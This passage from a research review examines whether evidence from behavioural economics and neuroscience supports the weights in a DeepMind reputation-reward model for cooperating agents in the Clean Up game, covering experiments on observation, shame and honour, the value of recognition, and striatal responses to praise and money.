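These comparisons can conflict. Suppose an agent's cleaning record falls from 20 to 10 while the group's average stays at 8. With a getting-ahead weight of 0.18, its penalty shrinks from 2.16 points per step to 0.36, so the agent is better off. A person who hates losing standing would feel worse, while someone who cares only about public labels might feel nothing if nobody announced the change.

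### How much observation raises giving

Being watched makes people slightly more generous on average. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers with 788,164 participants. The average correlation between being observed and helping was 0.141. If giving follows a bell curve and the observed and unobserved groups are equally large, an observed person gives more than an unobserved one about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if being observed made no difference. In social dilemmas such as public goods games, the correlation was 0.251, which corresponds to about 64 percent.

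The size of the effect depended on the kind of study:

| Studies with a larger effect | Correlation | Studies with a smaller effect | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated decisions | 0.269 | Single decisions | 0.106 |
| Social dilemmas | 0.251 | Bargaining games | 0.119 |
| Others can respond to the giver later | 0.248 | Others cannot respond | 0.119 |
| Laboratory | 0.170 | Outside the laboratory | 0.077 |

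These features often occur together, and when Bradley and colleagues analysed them jointly, only repetition still made a significant difference. The effects also varied widely for reasons the table doesn't capture. The spread the researchers estimated implies that observation would reduce generosity in roughly a fifth of settings.

People gave somewhat more when they were observed, even if nobody could reward or punish them within the experiment. The correlation between being observed and giving was 0.352 when the observers were bystanders who only watched, and 0.154 when they were fellow participants. Bradley and colleagues had expected fellow participants to have the most influence, because they can respond to what they see. The figure for bystanders comes from only 12 studies, but it is hard to explain if people give only to earn better treatment later in the game.

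Identifying contributors can greatly increase contributions in public goods games. Samek and Sheremeta (2013), in *Recognizing Contributors*, found that average contributions rose from 29.3 to 55.3 percent of the endowment when players saw names and photographs beside the amounts. They compare this with the average of 48.1 percent in a 2004 experiment by Andreoni and Petrie, which also showed photographs. The 2002 experiment by Milinski and colleagues does not measure the effect of observation, because all its players could see one another's contributions and only the chance of later rewards differed.

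A person who gives more when others are watching may be trying to avoid last place or to reach first. To tell these motives apart, researchers have to publicly identify only the lowest givers or only the highest.

### Naming only the lowest or only the highest

In *Shame and honour drive cooperation*, Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment with 180 first-year students at the University of British Columbia. The students played in groups of six drawn from the same class, so they would keep meeting after the experiment. In each of 12 rounds, a player could put one dollar into a common pool or keep it. A public screen showed every player's contributions under a pseudonym.

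In the shame version, players knew from the start that the two who had given least after ten rounds would have to stand before the group and write their names under "I donated least". In the honour version, the two most generous players wrote their names under "I donated most". Nobody revealed their name in the control version.

Over the first ten rounds, groups gave an average of $33.80 under the threat of shame, $32.60 with the prospect of honour and $22.10 in the control version, out of a possible $60. Both increases over the control were statistically significant. Jacquet and colleagues had expected shame to work better, but found no significant difference between the two. With only ten groups in each version, they could have missed a large difference. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about $9 in favour of honour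 to about $12 in favour of shame. The difference could therefore be about as large as the effects of shame and honour, which were $10 to $12.

The prospect of shame affected more than just the stingiest players, and the prospect of honour affected more than just the most generous. The two lowest contributors gave about $3 each under shame and $2.40 under honour, and the two highest gave $7.70 under shame and $8 under honour, but neither difference was significant.

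Samek and Sheremeta ran a similar comparison with 160 students at Purdue University and found a clear asymmetry. Students played in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. Each player received 80 francs per round, and every franc put into the pool paid each member 0.4 francs. After each round, all players saw the five contributions in order of size, but which names and photographs appeared beside them depended on the version of the experiment.

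| Contributors named | Average contribution | Average in last five rounds | Players giving at least 75% in round one | Players giving at most 25% in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 15% | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| All five | 55.3% | 34% | 52.5% | 10.0% |
| Two highest | 34.8% | 17% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Two lowest | 56.1% | 29% | 42.5% | 17.5% |

Naming only the two lowest contributors raised giving as much as naming everyone, although giving declined faster over the rounds. Naming only the two highest had no detectable effect (p = 0.92 when each group is treated as one observation). Samek and Sheremeta conclude that avoiding shame motivates people more strongly than seeking prestige, and suggest loss aversion as a possible reason. They take the median contributor as the reference point, so ranking below the median counts as a loss of image and ranking above it as a gain.

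Shame could also sustain full contributions better than honour even if people felt both equally strongly. Suppose that being named among the lowest two is as bad as being named among the highest two is good. If all five players give their full 80 francs and chance breaks the tie, each has a 40 percent chance of being named. A player who gives nothing instead saves a net 48 francs. In the honour version, that player loses the 40 percent chance of being named, so giving nothing is better for them unless the pride is worth at least 120 francs. In the shame version, their chance of being named rises from 40 to 100 percent, so giving nothing is better unless the shame is at least as bad as losing 80 francs.

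This doesn't explain why the two experiments had different results. By the same reasoning, shame would have a larger advantage in Jacquet and colleagues' groups of six, because each player in a tie has only a one in three chance of being named.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In *Selective Recognition*, Samek and Sheremeta (2015) found in a field experiment on charitable donations that recognition worked best when they named only the highest or only the lowest donors. They compare naming the highest donors to a tournament with a prize for coming first, and naming the lowest to one with a penalty for coming last. Two voting experiments discussed in their 2013 paper favour shame. In one, reminding people that they had failed to vote in the past raised turnout more than reminding them that they had voted. In the other, the threat of printing non-voters' names in a newspaper had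 the largest effect.

The laboratory experiments also show that the DeepMind formula misses an effect by leaving out the audience. Showing players' names raised contributions by about half in one experiment and nearly doubled them in the other. The formula's reputation reward predicts no such difference, because players in every version could see how their contributions compared with the rest of the group, under pseudonyms in Vancouver and in a ranked list at Purdue.

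### What recognition is worth in money

Contributions show only indirectly how much people value their reputation. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues measured this directly in *The Welfare Effects of Pride and Shame* (2022), and Fries (2023) reanalysed their data in *Replication Report*. Participants did a task that earned points for charity. Before starting, they stated how much they would pay for other participants to see their score, or how much they would need to be paid to accept it. They answered separately for 18 ranges of possible scores, under rules that made honest answers the best strategy.

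Public recognition raised scores by 13 to 14 percent in all three samples. Fries found two small coding errors in the original analysis, but correcting them did not change its conclusions. The corrected results include a curve for each sample relating the value of recognition to the score. The last two columns below are calculated from those curves.

| Sample | Average score without recognition or payment | Score at which recognition is worth nothing | Loss from falling 500 points below average, divided by gain from rising 500 above |
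|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 808 | about 540 | 1.5 |
| Berkeley students | 990 | about 980 | 1.1 |
| Boston University class | 816 | about 1,480 | 0.9 |

Falling behind was at most 1.5 times as bad as getting ahead was good, and the curvature differed clearly from zero only in the online sample. These figures, the closest available to a ratio between being below average and being above it, are far below 15.

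The value of recognition also kept rising for scores above the average, up to the top of the range, so people liked being ahead. The fitted curves are smooth and would blur a sharp corner at the average, but they would still have peaked well inside the range if the value of recognition had followed the same pattern as the reputation reward. However, these curves average over many people. When Fries fitted a curve to each person's answers, the shapes varied substantially, and the classification included a hump-shaped type, which rises to a peak and then falls, as the reputation reward does.

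People also did not always judge themselves against the average. In the Boston class, someone with an average score would have paid to keep it hidden, while in the online sample even someone with a score well below average would have wanted it shown. McKee and colleagues' formula uses the group average as the standard for everyone.

The comparison with Clean Up is limited because the points in this experiment went to charity, so other participants could not free-ride on a high scorer's work. McKee and colleagues attribute the getting-ahead penalty to the risk of being exploited, but this experiment measures the value of looking generous without that risk.

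### Falling below one's own earlier rank

*Loss Aversion in Social Image Concerns* (Petrishcheva, Riener and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2020) is the most direct test of loss aversion in reputation. It tested whether people would lie more to repair a damaged image of their intelligence than to improve a rising one. In the laboratory experiment, held in Düsseldorf, 345 people solved 48 visual puzzles in two halves of 24. Another 38 served as observers, one man and one woman in each session. The instructions said that such puzzles measure an important part of intelligence and that employers use similar ones in recruitment. Everyone received €12 for the task, regardless of their score.

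The experiment went as follows:

1. Some participants began with the easier half and others with the harder half, as chance decided.
2. They learned how they ranked against 413 students who had solved the same puzzles in an earlier study, and showed this rank to the two observers, who checked and stamped it.
3. They solved the remaining puzzles and privately learned their new rank, based on all 48. People who had started with the easy half usually fell, and people who had started with the hard half usually rose.
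4. They rolled a die twice where nobody could see it and reported the numbers. The first number went onto the comparison group's score and the second onto their own.
5. They showed the resulting final rank to the observers, who could also see how far it had moved from the first.

A participant could therefore look cleverer by reporting a low first number and a high second one. The observers didn't know about the die, so nobody risked looking like a liar. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one participant had lied, but honest reports would average 3.5 for both rolls. The reported numbers averaged 3.43 for the comparison group's roll and 4.03 for the participant's own.

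Petrishcheva and colleagues then compared the 132 people whose rank had fallen with the 213 whose rank had risen or stayed the same. Across the whole sample, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they lied (p = 0.40). Among the half who said they cared most about others' opinions, people whose rank had fallen lied more, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.075) and depended on the cutoff the researchers chose for caring.

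The results were stronger for small changes in rank, which also help distinguish loss aversion from another explanation. People who had fallen in rank and people who had risen ended with similar ranks on average, but those who had fallen might lie more simply because each improvement in image matters less than the one before. That would produce a gradual change in lying, whereas loss aversion implies a sudden change at the point where a loss becomes a gain. Among people whose rank had moved by no more than ten percentage points, those who had fallen inflated the gap between their two rolls by 1.2 to 1.5 points more than those who had risen. The difference was about 2 points among people who cared about their image, and there was no significant difference among the others.

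This is good evidence that losing image can motivate people more than gaining it, at least among people who care what others think. The 2020 version adds that the effect appeared among people with a high first rank, who had a reputation to lose. But participants compared themselves with their own earlier rank and never learned how the others had done. An agent with the reputation reward has no memory of its earlier standing, apart from what remains in its fading record, and is not penalized for falling from first place to the average.

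The domain also differs, since a concern for looking clever led people to cheat, while the model assumes that a concern for reputation leads people to help. The size of the lies does not measure how much worse a loss felt, because nobody knows how uncomfortable the participants found each extra point of lying. Even people who had risen had some reason to exaggerate. Participants on average solved as many puzzles as the earlier students, who had no audience, and Petrishcheva and colleagues took this as a sign that the participants did not mind showing off.

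### Why getting ahead might be unpleasant

Loss aversion implies a reward for getting ahead, so a penalty for it needs separate support. Samek and Sheremeta's experiment provides some evidence of an aversion to being exploited. They estimated how players changed their contributions after a round in which they had been among the two highest or two lowest contributors. The estimates are in francs and compare these players with the middle contributor, holding constant their own previous contribution and the group's.

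| Contributors named | Change after being in the top two | Change after being in the bottom two |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8.7 | +8.2 |
| All five | −6.8 | +5.1 |
| Two highest | −17.9 | +5.3 |
| Two lowest | −9.7 | +13.7 |

High contributors cut back in every version, and about twice as much when only their names appeared. In that version, everyone could see who was paying for the free riders, but not who the free riders were. Samek and Sheremeta suggest that the high contributors did not want to look like "suckers". If so, people dislike being seen to be exploited as well as being exploited. But a player might also cut back after enjoying a moment of recognition, or to save money.

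The honoured players in Jacquet and colleagues' experiment also cut their contributions, from about 80 cents per round before the ceremony to 55 cents in the final round. But the shamed players' contributions fell from about 30 cents to 15, so honour did not discourage people more than shame did.

Samek and Sheremeta also cite Fischbacher and Gächter's finding that people prefer to give slightly less than the group's average. This preference is closer to the squared penalty discussed earlier, which drives contributions down to zero, than to the reputation reward.

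A generous person may also have reason to fear being expelled or punished by the group. Parks and Stone (2010), in *The Desire to Expel Unselfish Members from the Group*, found that people often wanted to remove a member who gave a lot to a public good and used little of it. Some thought this member set an undesirable standard, and others thought the member was breaking the rules. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game with punishment in 16 cities. In some of them, including Athens and Muscat, players often paid to punish people who had given as much as they had or more. This was rare in Boston and Nottingham, so it may have mattered little to the London participants in Clean Up.

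Competition for partners appears to make this hostility worse. *Why Hate the Good Guy?* (Pleasant and Barclay, 2018) found that players punished high contributors more when competing to be chosen for a later game. A person who looks bad beside a generous rival can give more or try to make the rival give less, so competitive altruism can discourage generosity as well as encourage it.

In the DeepMind model, this kind of resentment would come from the falling-behind weight, because an agent that cleans more raises the average and so lowers the reward of every agent below that average. If those agents ticketed the best cleaner, it would lose extrinsic reward and could learn to clean less even with a β of zero. Punishment of generous members therefore gives people a reason to avoid getting ahead, but it doesn't show that they find getting ahead unpleasant in itself.

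### Whether any study supports fifteen to one

The studies measure different things, and most of them do not compare people's feelings above and below the group's average contribution.

| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley and colleagues | Observed or unobserved | No separate effects for falling behind and getting ahead |
| Jacquet and colleagues | Bad name or good name | Similar effects on giving |
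| Samek and Sheremeta, laboratory | Bad name or good name | Only the bad name had a clear effect |
| Samek and Sheremeta, field | Bad name or good name | Both worked |
| Fries, using Butera and colleagues' data | Scores above or below average | Ratio of 0.9 to 1.5, with getting ahead pleasant |
| Petrishcheva and colleagues | Own earlier rank | Losses mattered more, by an unknown ratio |

Samek and Sheremeta's estimates of how players adjusted their giving come closest to the comparison in the formula. When no names appeared, players raised their contributions after being near the bottom by about as much as they lowered them after being near the top. These equal adjustments don't imply equal weights, because raising a contribution costs money and lowering it saves money. If players adjust in proportion to what they can gain, α exceeds β by 1.5. For example, α and β could be 1.6 and 0.1, a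 ratio of 16, or 3.0 and 1.5, a ratio of 2. They could also be 1.0 and −0.5, and the negative β would mean that people enjoy being ahead.

This problem would remain even with much more data of the same kind. In the token game, a small penalty for getting ahead leads to the same contributions as a small bonus, so a model can reproduce people's contributions even if its β has the wrong sign.

More recent work has not filled the gap. Hughes and colleagues (2025) did not estimate the weights from people's behaviour, and the decal experiment in Freer and colleagues (2026) concerns purchases rather than contributions.

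Researchers could estimate the ratio by adapting Butera and colleagues' method to Clean Up. Before an episode, players would state how much they would pay to make their cleaning bar look slightly longer to the others, at different positions above and below the group's average. Their answers would show how quickly the value of a good record changes on each side of the average, separately from what players give up by cleaning. To test whether fear of exploitation makes people dislike being ahead, the researchers could repeat the questions in a version where the apples go to a charity instead of to the other players.

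## What brain studies show about reputation and reward

People who like having a better reputation than their peers may contribute as much as people who only want to avoid a worse one. Researchers might be able to tell these motives apart by recording brain activity as people learn where they stand. McKee and colleagues cited brain studies in support of their model. Their only reference for the assumption that "reputation is encoded as an intrinsic reward" was a 2010 paper on trust games by Phan and others. They cited the same paper, along with two others on praise and money, for the assumption that the motive can operate within minutes. In 2025, Hughes and colleagues dropped the intrinsic reward assumption from their list, but still cited Phan's paper for the timescale and as one of many sources on identifiability as a way to encourage cooperation.

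Most of this research uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the rise in blood oxygen a few seconds after nerve cells become more active. The scanner measures this signal in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of cells. The studies concentrate on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards such as food, drink and money. Its main parts are the caudate nucleus and the putamen. Its lower portion, the ventral striatum, includes the nucleus accumbens.

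### Praise and money

*Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), by Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato, compared social and monetary rewards in 19 people. On one day, participants picked cards in the scanner and won 0, 30 or 60 yen per card. The researchers had decided in advance whether each block of eight turns would pay a lot, a little or nothing. Participants then filled in personality questionnaires and introduced themselves to a video camera, believing that other people would judge them.

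On another day, participants saw their own photograph with words that supposedly described the impression they had made. The researchers had actually chosen the words, again in blocks that offered high, low or no social reward. Participants also saw descriptions of other people, so that the researchers could check whether positive words are pleasant whoever they describe.

Praise and money activated overlapping areas of the striatum. The researchers took this as support for a "common neural currency", a single scale on which the brain can weigh very different rewards. *For Love or Money* (Saxe and Haushofer, 2008), a commentary in the same issue of *Neuron*, described this experiment and another on social status in similar terms. The idea is attractive because a person who gives up money for a good reputation must compare the two. The DeepMind model relies on a similar assumption when it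 adds the reputation penalty to the points from apples.

However, overlap is weak evidence for a common scale. If one group of cells responded to praise and another to money, but both were in the same voxel, the scanner would show activity there in either case. In 2017, Wake and Izuma reanalyzed the 2008 data for finer patterns in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards*. If the same cells respond to both rewards, the voxels that respond most to money should also tend to respond most to praise.

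The average correlation between the two patterns in the left caudate nucleus was 0.069, which was statistically significant but very small. The left putamen had also responded to both rewards, but the correlation there was not significant. A wider search of the striatum found correlations in the nucleus accumbens on both sides, peaking at about 0.1.

Wake and Izuma also trained a computer program to tell high reward from no reward using activity in the left caudate nucleus. They trained it on one kind of reward and tested it on both. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

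| Program trained on | Correct for money | Correct for praise |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Praise | 55.3% | 56.6% |

A program trained only on scans from money rewards recognised praise as often as money. This is better evidence of a shared code than the overlap, but the accuracy was low and the data came from the same 19 people. Wake and Izuma infer that only a small subset of cells responds to both rewards. They cite recordings from individual cells in animals, including one study in which 6 percent of striatal cells in monkeys responded to both juice and social images. The weak correlation does not measure the share of such cells, because noise in the scans also lowers correlations.

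More recent studies usually find some overlap, but they tend to use smiling faces or animated characters as the social reward. These are less like reputation than the praise used in the 2008 experiment. *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, a 2025 study of 20 adults, found that the upper part of the striatum responded when people expected either money or a social reward. *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward*, a 2024 study of psychosis, found overlapping responses in the ventral striatum and several other regions.

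In *Your smile won't affect me*, a 2023 study of about 120 people, the ventral striatum responded when participants expected a happy face but not when they expected a picture of a wallet with coins. Participants rated the faces as more rewarding than the wallets. The overlap between brain responses to social and monetary rewards may therefore depend on how appealing each reward is.

### Whose reputation Phan and colleagues studied

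McKee and colleagues cited *Reputation for reciprocity engages the brain reward center* (Phan, Sripada and colleagues, 2010) for the idea that reputation is an intrinsic reward. In a brain scanner, 36 healthy adults played repeated trust games, deciding whether to entrust money to fictional partners. Some partners consistently returned a share and so gained a reputation for reciprocity, while others did not.

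Two brain regions involved in valuing rewards, the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex (behind the eyes), responded when a partner returned money. The ventral striatum responded only when the partner had a reputation for returning money.

These reputations belonged to the partners, not to the people being scanned. The experiment suggests that a partner's reputation changes how rewarding their cooperation is. It does not show that people find their own good reputation rewarding, let alone that they dislike having a worse reputation than their peers. The 2008 experiment on praise, which McKee and colleagues cited for other assumptions, would have been a better reference for reputation as a reward.

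Brain responses in trust games may also reflect expected income. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* describes a meta-analysis by Bellucci and colleagues of brain activity during decisions to trust. The ventral striatum was likely to be active in repeated games, where a partner can return the favour later, but not in one-shot games. This pattern fits the view that people cooperate as an investment at least as well as the view that being cooperative is internally rewarding.

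### Giving while being watched

*Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum* (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2009) is more relevant because it tested people's own generosity in front of apparent observers. Participants in a scanner decided whether to give 500 yen to each of 78 charities or keep the money. They made each decision twice, once while two observers appeared to watch by video and once while the screen showed two empty chairs. The observers were recorded actors who kept their faces neutral so that participants got no approval or disapproval during the task. One randomly chosen decision was carried out.

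The 23 people in the analysis donated 33.3 times on average when watched and 31.3 times when alone, a small but statistically significant difference (two-sided p = 0.019). The difference came from charities that participants considered moderately important. Observers made no significant difference for the most or least important ones. When asked whether the observers had influenced them, 21 of the 22 people who answered said no, so people may respond to an audience without realizing they do.

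Izuma and colleagues predicted that the presence of observers would increase activity in the ventral striatum before a donation, because participants expect approval as well as the satisfaction of giving. They also predicted that observers would reduce activity there before a refusal, because expected disapproval lowers the value of keeping the money.

The results supported only the prediction about approval. Activity in the left ventral striatum before a donation was significantly higher when participants thought they were being watched. Before a refusal it tended to be lower, but the difference was not significant on either side of the brain (p > 0.18). A clear decrease before refusals would have been closer to the DeepMind model, which assumes a penalty for looking less generous. The study provides no clear evidence for such a penalty, but it doesn't rule one out, because a sample of 23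 could easily miss a moderate effect.

The method also favoured the predicted pattern. The researchers expected activity in the striatum to be highest before watched donations and before unwatched refusals, and they searched only the parts where it had risen significantly in both cases. Random noise that raised the measured activity in those cases would have helped a voxel qualify for the search and then counted as evidence for the prediction, so the reported effect is probably exaggerated.

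Izuma and colleagues call approval an "extrinsic" benefit of donating and reserve "intrinsic" for the satisfaction of giving itself. They describe earlier studies that found activity in the striatum even when people gave anonymously. The striatum thus responds to money, the satisfaction of giving and the prospect of approval, the three motives that Bénabou and Tirole separate in their model. Researchers can't tell from striatal activity alone which of these motives led someone to give.

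Qu, Hu and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these motives in *Neurocomputational mechanisms at play when weighing concerns for extrinsic rewards, moral values, and social image*. Participants decided whether to earn money by supporting a bad cause and whether to sacrifice money for a good one, sometimes in private and sometimes in public. For both kinds of decision, a network that included the anterior cingulate cortex, the anterior insula and the right temporoparietal junction was more active in public.

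Many studies associate the temporoparietal junction with thinking about what other people believe. If it has that role here, concern for image involves considering an audience's opinion. The reputation reward leaves this out because it compares agents' cleaning records directly. But the region is also involved in many other tasks, including paying attention, so it may be active simply because an audience makes people more alert.

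### Knowing that a reputation pays

Scanners record brain activity that accompanies a decision, while brain stimulation can test whether a region contributes to it. In *Disrupting the prefrontal cortex diminishes the human ability to build a good reputation* (2009), Knoch, Schneider and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region behind the side of the forehead that is involved in self-control. Participants then played trust games as the person who receives money and decides how much to return. In some games, future partners could see how the participant had behaved before.

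Disrupting the region on the right side, but not the left, made people worse at building a good reputation. They were no less generous when reputation was not at stake, and they still understood what fairness required and how a good reputation would benefit them later. Knoch and colleagues concluded that these participants could no longer resist taking the money immediately.

This fits well with the account in which people invest in reputation for later payoffs, because giving up money now for a later benefit takes self-control. In the DeepMind model, by contrast, an agent with a lower reputation than its peers starts to reduce its penalty on the same step that it cleans. If people felt a similar relief immediately, they should need less self-control to be generous. The stimulation might also have weakened an immediate discomfort about looking selfish, which the experiment did not measure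 separately.

### Comparing oneself with others

The reputation reward depends on a comparison with peers, and the best-known brain studies of such comparisons concern pay. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), Fliessbach and colleagues scanned pairs of people in adjacent scanners while both earned money for correct answers on a simple estimation task. The response in a participant's ventral striatum depended on the other person's pay as well as the participant's own.

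*Neural evidence for inequality-averse social preferences* (Tricomi et al., 2010) reports an experiment that made one member of each pair richer at the start. Both members then evaluated further payments from the experimenter to themselves and to the other person. In the richer participants, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, another region involved in valuing rewards, responded more to payments to the other person than to payments to themselves. The poorer participants showed the opposite pattern.

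These results resemble the guilt and envy in Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion. Neither experiment involved contributing to a public good, so neither supports the reputation reward specifically. In the token game, a player who gives less than the others earns more, so anyone who enjoys earning more than others has a motive to give less. A concern for reputation would have to outweigh that motive.

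The status experiment that Saxe and Haushofer discussed comes closer to testing whether people dislike ranking below others. Caroline Zink and colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health had people play a game for money alongside players who supposedly ranked above or below them. In Scientific American's *For the Brain, Cash Is Good, Status Is Better*, Zink said that status influenced people even when they were not competing directly. The institute also reported that brain areas associated with emotional pain and frustration became more active when participants did worse than a lower-ranked player. However, the ranks reflected skill, and someone who is upset about losing to a weaker player may not mind being less generous than others.

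In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self*, participants read words that they thought others had used to describe them. The more strongly a participant's nucleus accumbens responded to their own gains in reputation, relative to other people's gains, the more they used social media. But the researchers made this comparison themselves, by subtracting one response from the other. Participants did not learn whether they ranked above or below anyone, and the study measured responses only to gains.

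In their reanalysis, Wake and Izuma also found that activity when participants received high praise resembled activity when they saw somebody else receive little praise, in all four parts of the striatum examined. They suggest that people may take pleasure in another person's low standing because it improves their own, but they describe this as speculative. The result came from an exploratory search through all pairs of nine conditions, and the pattern for others' low praise was consistent in only two of the four areas.

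If the suggestion is right, it supports only part of the reward formula. When one of five agents' records falls by 5 units, the group average falls by 1. Under the printed formula with the middle weights, an agent that remains below the average loses 2.7 fewer points per step, so it benefits from the other agent's decline. But an agent already above the average loses 0.18 points more per step, whereas people who enjoy seeing others do badly would presumably still enjoy it when they are ahead.

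### From brain activity to a motive

Reverse inference is the neuroscientific term for concluding from activity in a brain region that a person is having a particular experience. The more often the region is active for other reasons, the weaker the conclusion. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the striatum responds in 90 percent of tasks that people find rewarding and 30 percent of tasks that they do not. If a new task is equally likely to be rewarding or not, a response raises the probability that it is rewarding from 50 to 75 percent.

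Identifying which reward is at work is even harder. *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, a 2013 review, lists a good reputation, charitable giving, sharing winnings with friends and watching someone else succeed among the things that increase striatal activity. The response to another person's success makes it especially hard to treat this activity as a sign of rivalry.

The early samples were also small. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a study of 19 people has about a 54 percent chance of detecting an average effect half as large as its standard deviation across people. The chance is lower when researchers search many parts of the brain, because they then need a stricter threshold. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

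Even a reliable response to praise would not show whether people seek a good reputation or avoid a bad one. The reputation reward is never positive, whereas the praise experiments appear to show people gaining something pleasant. This may not be a contradiction, because increased activity in the striatum can also mean that an outcome was better than expected. Someone who feared a bad evaluation might show the same increase out of relief.

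The sign of a reward also matters less than how the reward changes with reputation. Adding the same number of points to every agent's reward on every step would not change the best policy in an episode of fixed length, even if it turned all the penalties into bonuses. The distinctive prediction is that reward rises steeply until a person's record reaches the group's average and then falls slightly. If people want to outdo their peers, reward should keep rising beyond the average.

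No published brain study appears to have measured this curve. An experimenter could do so by scanning people while showing them how far their contributions are above or below their group's average, using many different distances. The group's total contributions and each participant's earnings would have to stay the same, or the brain response might reflect money instead of reputation.
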